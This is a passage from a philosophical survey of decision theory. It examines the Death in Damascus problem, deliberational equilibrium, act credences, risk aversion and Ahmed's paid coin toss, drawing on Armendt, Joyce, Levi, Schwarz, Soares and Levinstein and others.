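According to Armendt, Egan's intuition comes from stopping after one step of deliberation. Mary first thinks that she should shoot. She infers that she will shoot, and so that she probably has the lesion and will miss. Refraining now looks better, but by this point causal decision theory recommends it too. Armendt says Egan mistakenly holds the theory to advice that suited Mary's earlier credences. A further step would make her confident that she will refrain, which would raise the value of shooting to 6, and Egan gives no reason for stopping before that step.

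Joyce suspects that framing and loss aversion lead people to give the possible loss of 30 too much weight. Armendt doubts this, because Egan stresses what Mary comes to expect rather than how much she dreads it.

Solomon takes the aversion more seriously. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory in which an agent may be averse to risk in utility itself. The value of an act with two possible outcomes is the utility of the worse outcome, plus the difference between the two utilities multiplied by a function of the better outcome's probability. Solomon's example squares that probability. For Mary at her starting point, this gives −30 + 40 × 0.8² = −4.4, so she should refrain.

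Solomon does not discuss Mary but gets a similar result for another of Egan's cases. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but he thinks that only a psychopath would press it. Pressing is worth 45 to Paul if he is risk-neutral and −7.25 if he is risk-averse. Solomon takes no side on whether such risk aversion is rational. Causal decision theorists can adopt Buchak's theory if they think it is, or dismiss the intuition against pressing as a familiar mistake if they think it isn't.

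Risk aversion explains why the intuition favours the safe option, which Armendt's account does not quite do. If Mary had started out nearly sure that she had the lesion, one step of deliberation would have favoured shooting, but probably few people's intuitions would have changed. Risk aversion makes no difference for the man in Damascus, however, because, as Solomon points out, the options in a symmetric problem all carry the same risks. Squaring the probabilities lowers the value of each city at equilibrium from 5 to 2.5, so the cities remain tied.

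### Stopping at 0.6

Suppose the man stops deliberating early, at p = 0.6, where staying is worth 5.8 and going is worth 4.2. Armendt would let him stay in Damascus and would consider going a mistake. Harper would have him toss a coin if he can. Arntzenius would say that the man has already made a mistake by stopping at 0.6, and that it makes no difference which city he goes to. Joyce would let him stay, because staying is one of the tied options at equilibrium, but would not accept the higher value of staying at 0.6 as his reason if he could have kept deliberating without losing anything by it.

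Armendt finds support in Skyrms's 1990 book, where Skyrms wrote that an agent who has to act before reaching equilibrium is no more likely to respond badly than well, "in the absence of special knowledge". Her present expected utilities may differ from those she would have at the moment of truth, but they are her best estimate of them. But the man in Damascus does have special knowledge, because he knows that if he decides to stay and notices his decision, the value of staying will fall to 1.

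Further deliberation is surprisingly hard to justify by what he can expect to gain from it. By his current credences, continuing to equilibrium and then picking a city at random is worth 0.5 × 5.8 + 0.5 × 4.2 = 5, which is less than the 5.8 he assigns to staying now. Armendt suggests that an agent should seek more information when doing so has at least as much expected utility as acting at once. By that test, the man should stop thinking immediately, even if the thinking itself has no downside. This can't be right, because the figure of 5.8 depends on his being 60 per cent confident that he will go to Aleppo, and he can't remain that confident while deciding to stay.

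Joyce's answer is therefore better for a man who has all night to deliberate. He may stay in Damascus, but he should not believe that he is safer there. If he has to leave immediately or not at all, 5.8 and 4.2 are the best figures he has, and Armendt is right that he should act on them. According to Armendt, Joyce would agree that an agent may act before reaching equilibrium when the drawbacks of further deliberation are large enough.

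## Objections from self-prediction, predictable indecision and a paid coin toss

Skyrms's model assumes that the man in Damascus, while still deciding whether to go to Aleppo, has a credence p that he will go. Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, thought that an agent should have no such credence. His slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction, and he defended it again in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007).

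### Betting on one's own choice

Levi's argument uses a common measure of credence, the most someone would pay for a bet that returns 1 if a claim is true. Someone who would pay up to 0.4 has a credence of 0.4 in the claim. Suppose the man is at p = 0.6, where staying is worth 5.8 and going is worth 4.2, and someone offers him a bet that returns 1 if he stays. His credence in staying is 0.4, so he should pay at most 0.4. But he already prefers to stay, and staying wins the bet. If he pays 0.9 and stays, he gets 5.9 instead of 5.8, and he gains at any price below 1. By this measure, then, he is certain that he will stay.

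Levi adds that an agent must regard each of his options as something he might do. If a man is certain that he will stay, going is no longer an option for him. By this reasoning, the only options anyone ever has are the ones he ought to choose, and a theory of rational choice could never rule out an option. Levi rejects that result and blames the assumption that agents have credences about their own options. He does not think such credences are contradictory in themselves, but he thinks that if they cannot be used to price bets, they are a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

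If Levi is right that a deliberating agent cannot have credences about his own acts, Skyrms's agent must give up q as well as p. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), notes that the ban extends to any event for which the agent's act is evidence. In Death in Damascus, p = (q − 0.1)/0.8, so a man with a credence q about where Death is could calculate p, his credence about where he himself will go. Without q, neither city has a causal expected utility. Levi accepted this kind of consequence and held that problems with predictors like Death are "not proper decision problems". Each city would still have an evidential value of 1, because that value uses only credences conditional on the act.

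This is a lot to give up, since the man must be in one city or the other tomorrow. Rabinowicz finds two faults in the argument. One is that a man who is willing to bet on staying and also stay may not be willing to make the bet by itself. In the same way, a driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he might fail to swerve. Levi replied that the man controls both the bet and the journey, so he can't doubt that he will stay if he chooses to bet and stay.

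The other, more serious fault is that offering the bet gives the man a new reason to stay, which changes the credence the bet was supposed to measure. A bet that nets him 2 if he stays moves the equilibrium from p = 0.5 to p = 0.375. Rabinowicz concludes that credences are less closely tied to bets than Levi assumed. He also describes an arrangement that avoids the problem. The man agrees to trade a bet on Aleppo at a stated price without any idea whether he will have to buy or sell it, so the agreement gives him no reason to prefer either city. If he judges the agreement by its worst expected result, at p = 0.6 he will accept only if the price is exactly 0.6 of the prize. Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty is rare, so the arrangement is impractical as a test and shows only that the credence could have some link to betting.

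James Joyce made a similar reply in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002). He writes that the failure of ordinary bets shows only that act credences are hard to measure (quoted in Liu and Price, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, 2019). He agrees with Levi that "I am likely to go, so I should go" is always bad reasoning. In Death in Damascus, p does affect the value of going, but only because it is evidence about where Death is.

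Wolfgang Spohn, who defended a thesis like Levi's, asked what act credences are for, given that an agent simply chooses the act he likes most. Rabinowicz uses Death in Damascus as part of his answer. Without the man's act credence p, it is hard to explain why his preference changes as he leans one way or the other. Joyce thinks act credences help explain how an agent comes to act. He also thinks an agent's beliefs about her own decisions can be self-fulfilling, so that becoming more confident she will do something gives her evidence that she will. In Death in Damascus, however, the only self-sustaining credence is p = 0.5.

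Liu and Price think much of this dispute is about words. Joyce speaks of a belief about one's decision where his opponents would speak of an intention. Liu and Price also observe that even someone who rejects act credences at the moment of choice can allow them between the steps of a longer deliberation, as beliefs about the intention formed so far. Skyrms's model can be read this way, with p at the start of each round representing how far the man's inclination has developed.

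Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rebuts many of the arguments for Levi's thesis and suggests further uses for act credences. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) replies that he overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) gives the example of neuroscientists who control a student's thoughts through a brain chip. They tell him that they plan to send him for a walk at lunchtime, and he predicts that he will go, but he has not decided to go by predicting it. Skyrms can accept this distinction between prediction and decision, since the man in Damascus uses p to estimate where Death is and still has to decide where to go.

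### An even chance that he does not expect to get

Suppose the man may have a credence about his own act. At equilibrium, each city has a causal expected utility of 5, the same as an even chance of survival would have. But his credence that he will survive is only 0.1. The table gives his credence in each combination of his location and Death's.

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
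| He goes to Aleppo | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| He stays in Damascus | 0.05 | 0.45 |

To calculate U for Aleppo, he adds his credences in the two cells where Death is in Damascus, which gives 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5, so going is worth 5. This sum includes the 0.45 credence that he will stay in Damascus and die there when he would have survived in Aleppo. His credence that he will survive includes only the two cells in which he and Death are in different cities, which gives 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, so his expected payoff is 1.

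Both figures are correct. The 5 measures how well he would do in a given city, with Death's location held fixed, and he needs it to compare Aleppo with Damascus. The 1 measures how well he expects to do. If his indecision will lead to either a journey or a night at home, and Death has probably foreseen which, then its value is 1. It would be 5 only if whatever breaks the tie had no connection with Death's prediction, and then his conditional credences would no longer be 0.9 and 0.1.

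Skyrms nevertheless values a state of indecision at the status quo value, which is 5 here. Plommer objects to this kind of averaging and insists that Death foresees which act a mixed decision will produce, not just the odds of each act. Otherwise a man could cheat Death half the time by mixing, which would undermine the story. Against such a predictor, a mixed decision is worth the average of what each act would be worth to someone sure of doing it. For the man in Damascus, that is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.

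Plommer proves that if neither of two pure acts is ratifiable, and the conditional credences stay fixed however the agent decides, then an agent who settles on a mixture of the two will prefer either pure act to the mixture. For example, Egan's Mary has a credence of 0.1875 at equilibrium that she will shoot. Shooting is worth −26 once she is sure she will do it, and refraining is worth 0, so her indecision is worth 0.1875 × (−26), or about −4.9. She would do better to refrain. Plommer therefore accepts Joyce's view that an agent at equilibrium may choose either pure act, but rejects his view that she may also choose any mixture of them.

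### Can a decision problem have no equilibrium?

Schwarz goes further, concluding that Skyrms's proof that deliberation always has an equilibrium no longer applies if indecision is worth only what the agent expects to get from it. In the running example, the man's indecision is worth 1 at every p between 0 and 1, while both cities are worth more than 1. A rule that seeks the good must then raise the total credence of the two cities, which is impossible because the total is already 1. Certainty about either city is not an equilibrium either, because neither city is ratifiable.

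In Schwarz's harder version of the problem, Death predicts a man's decision correctly 60 per cent of the time but always predicts how indecision will turn out. A man who decides on Aleppo has a 40 per cent chance of survival, so he values Aleppo at 4, but he now values Damascus at 6. If he stays undecided, he is certain to die. One could argue that he should simply choose a city, whichever it is, on Weirich's ground that the same objection applies to both.

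Schwarz is not sure that this is right. Every option may be irrational, decision theory may give no answer, or it may be indeterminate what the man may do. A backup rule for problems without equilibria would avoid these results, but Schwarz suspects that such a rule would also be tempting in problems that have them. He adds a third city, Homs, where the man would certainly be tortured. If the god Dionysos has foreseen that the man will go to Aleppo or Damascus, he will do something mildly unpleasant to him there. If he has foreseen Homs, he will gas both other cities. Going to Homs is ratifiable, because a man who has decided on it believes that the other two cities are deadly. Most people would still rather go to Aleppo or Damascus and risk the unpleasantness.

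In the comments on the post, Gallow replies that the 60 per cent case has an equilibrium as long as indecision is not counted as an option. If it is counted, with a payoff of 0 wherever Death is, there is still an equilibrium, in which the man has zero credence that he will choose indecision and a credence of one half in each city. But a man in that state is undecided. The theory would then both require and forbid indecision, so Gallow thinks its defenders should deny that indecision is an option. Schwarz agrees that it is not a further option, but answers that it may still be the solution to a decision problem. An account that allows this has to include the consequences of indecision.

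Gallow is right that p = 0.5 remains special. The cities are equally good at that point, and we can show this without assigning a value to indecision. But the further claim, that the man does as well by remaining undecided as by going to either city, fails. Someone who treats p only as a credence, as Arntzenius does, can drop that claim and keep the equilibrium.

Schwarz tests this retreat by giving Death a sister, who strikes down anyone who ends up unsure what he will do. It then seems foolish to deliberate until one is uncertain, even if the uncertainty is only a matter of credences. Joyce's reason for equilibrium can survive this case, because he wants the man's credences to reflect the evidence, and a threat is not evidence about where the man will go. The man would still have a practical reason to stop thinking before he reached p = 0.5, much as he might have a reason to take a pill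 that gave him a false but comforting belief.

In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) takes the credences at equilibrium to measure how strongly the agent is motivated towards each act once she has used all her evidence, and not only to predict what she will do. If these motives alone determine what she does, Joyce says, she will expect to behave as if she were randomising. The 5 and the 1 are still as far apart as before, since Death may be able to predict which motive she will act on.

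### Paying for a coin

In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Arif Ahmed lets the man pay a small fee to have a coin decide where he goes. Death can foresee whether he will use the coin but not how it will land. The man has an even chance of survival if he tosses the coin and one chance in ten if he chooses for himself. If survival is worth 10 and the fee is 1, tossing has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, compared with 1 for choosing.

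Causal decision theory seems to advise against the toss. Tossing has a causal expected utility of 4 wherever Death is, but the values of the two cities always add up to 10, so at least one of them is worth 5 or more. At Skyrms's equilibrium, the man is evenly divided between the cities and certain that he will not toss. The same would be true for any fee above zero. Ahmed thinks that the man obviously should toss and concludes that causal decision theory is false. Under evidential decision theory, tossing is worth 4 and choosing either city directly is worth 1, so the theory recommends the toss, as it would for any fee below 4. The formal model in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) also favours tossing, in a version where the coin is free and Death may toss one too.

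In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) use the example to argue against Joyce. They value the man's life at $1,000 and charge him $1 for the coin, so the toss is worth $499 and one of the cities is worth at least $500. They assume that an agent at equilibrium breaks the tie with a kind of mental coin, weighted to match his credences, and that Death can predict how this coin lands. Joyce permits but does not require an agent to choose this way. Soares and Levinstein add that, over many such problems, an agent with accurate credences should go to each city about as often as he expects to. They concede in a footnote that some other version of causal decision theory might recommend buying the coin.

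Under their own proposal, functional decision theory, an agent should ask what would happen if his decision procedure gave a different result. Death predicts the man by working through much the same procedure, so they treat Death's location as depending on the man's choice, which makes the coin worth buying.

They also offer an example meant to defeat every standard version of causal decision theory. The man can climb Mount Olympus, which is worth 500 if Death is there and −1 if not. Either city is worth 1,000 if Death is on Olympus, and at least 0 if he is not. Climbing is therefore worse than going to either city wherever Death is, but the man expects to get 500 by climbing and nothing in a city. The example adds little to the case against causal decision theory, because a causal theorist who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem has already rejected that kind of reasoning. Ahmed's coin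 is harder to dismiss because neither city is better than the toss in every case, so the causal theorist has no dominance argument against tossing.

### What Death can foresee

Schwarz replies, in a post also called *Dicing with death*, that Ahmed makes an unusual combination of assumptions, namely that Death cannot predict the coin but can predict whatever settles the man's indecision. Schwarz compares the two theories under all four combinations, assuming throughout that Death foresees straight decisions. The table gives average payoffs for a reliability of 0.9 and a fee of 1, although Schwarz's own Death is infallible. In every row, the causal agent is undecided between the cities.

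| Besides straight decisions, Death foresees | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| neither the coin nor the outcome of indecision | 5 | 4 |
| the coin only | 5 | 1 |
| the outcome of indecision only | 1 | 4 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The causal agent does better in the first two cases. In the first, the evidential agent pays for a coin even though indecision would have made her just as unpredictable for free. In the second, the coin is useless to her, so she just chooses a city. The evidential agent does better only in the third case, which is Ahmed's.

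The first two rows depend on the idea that a mind can act as a coin whose outcome Death can't foresee. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) applies a similar idea to Newcomb's problem, distinguishing an unpredictable physical process from "randomization" by internal mental operations. It argues that in one variant of the problem, causal reasoning can make the mental kind inevitable. That would help the man in Damascus only if Death could not follow those operations. The assumption in Ahmed's case is peculiar but coherent, since a man's whims might be easier to predict than a genuinely random coin. Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, also defends causal decision theory against the example, and describes the difficulty as "uncanny correlation".

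For the third case, Schwarz denies that causal decision theory recommends indecision. Indecision is not an equilibrium, because it is worth 1 to the man and both cities and the toss are worth more. Deciding to toss is not an equilibrium either, because a man who is sure he will toss has q at 0.5, and so values going straight to Aleppo at 5 and the toss at 4. The theory therefore recommends none of the options.

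Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd, and asks us to imagine that the fee is the loss of both arms. A man who is sure he will toss the coin can see that going straight to Aleppo would give him the same chance of survival and let him keep his arms. Perhaps we favour the toss only because we assume that some option must be rational and can see that neither city is. This has some force when the fee is horrific, but it does much less to explain why refusing the coin seems so foolish when the fee is 1.

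Schwarz also suggests that when there is no equilibrium, the man could fall back on choosing the state that is worth most to someone who is in it. Deciding to toss is then worth 4, while deciding on a city or remaining undecided is worth 1, so he should pay for the coin. For a settled decision, an evidential theorist would calculate the same value. A causal theorist who adopts this backup rule therefore agrees with Ahmed about the coin but can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where the rule does not apply because an equilibrium exists.

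One reason to adopt the rule does not depend on evidential decision theory. Once the man has decided on Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 1 to him, the toss 4 and Damascus 9. If he decides on Damascus, the values of the cities are reversed and the toss is still worth 4. Either way, the toss is better than the city he has decided on and worse than the other city, but if he switches to the other city, its value falls to 1.
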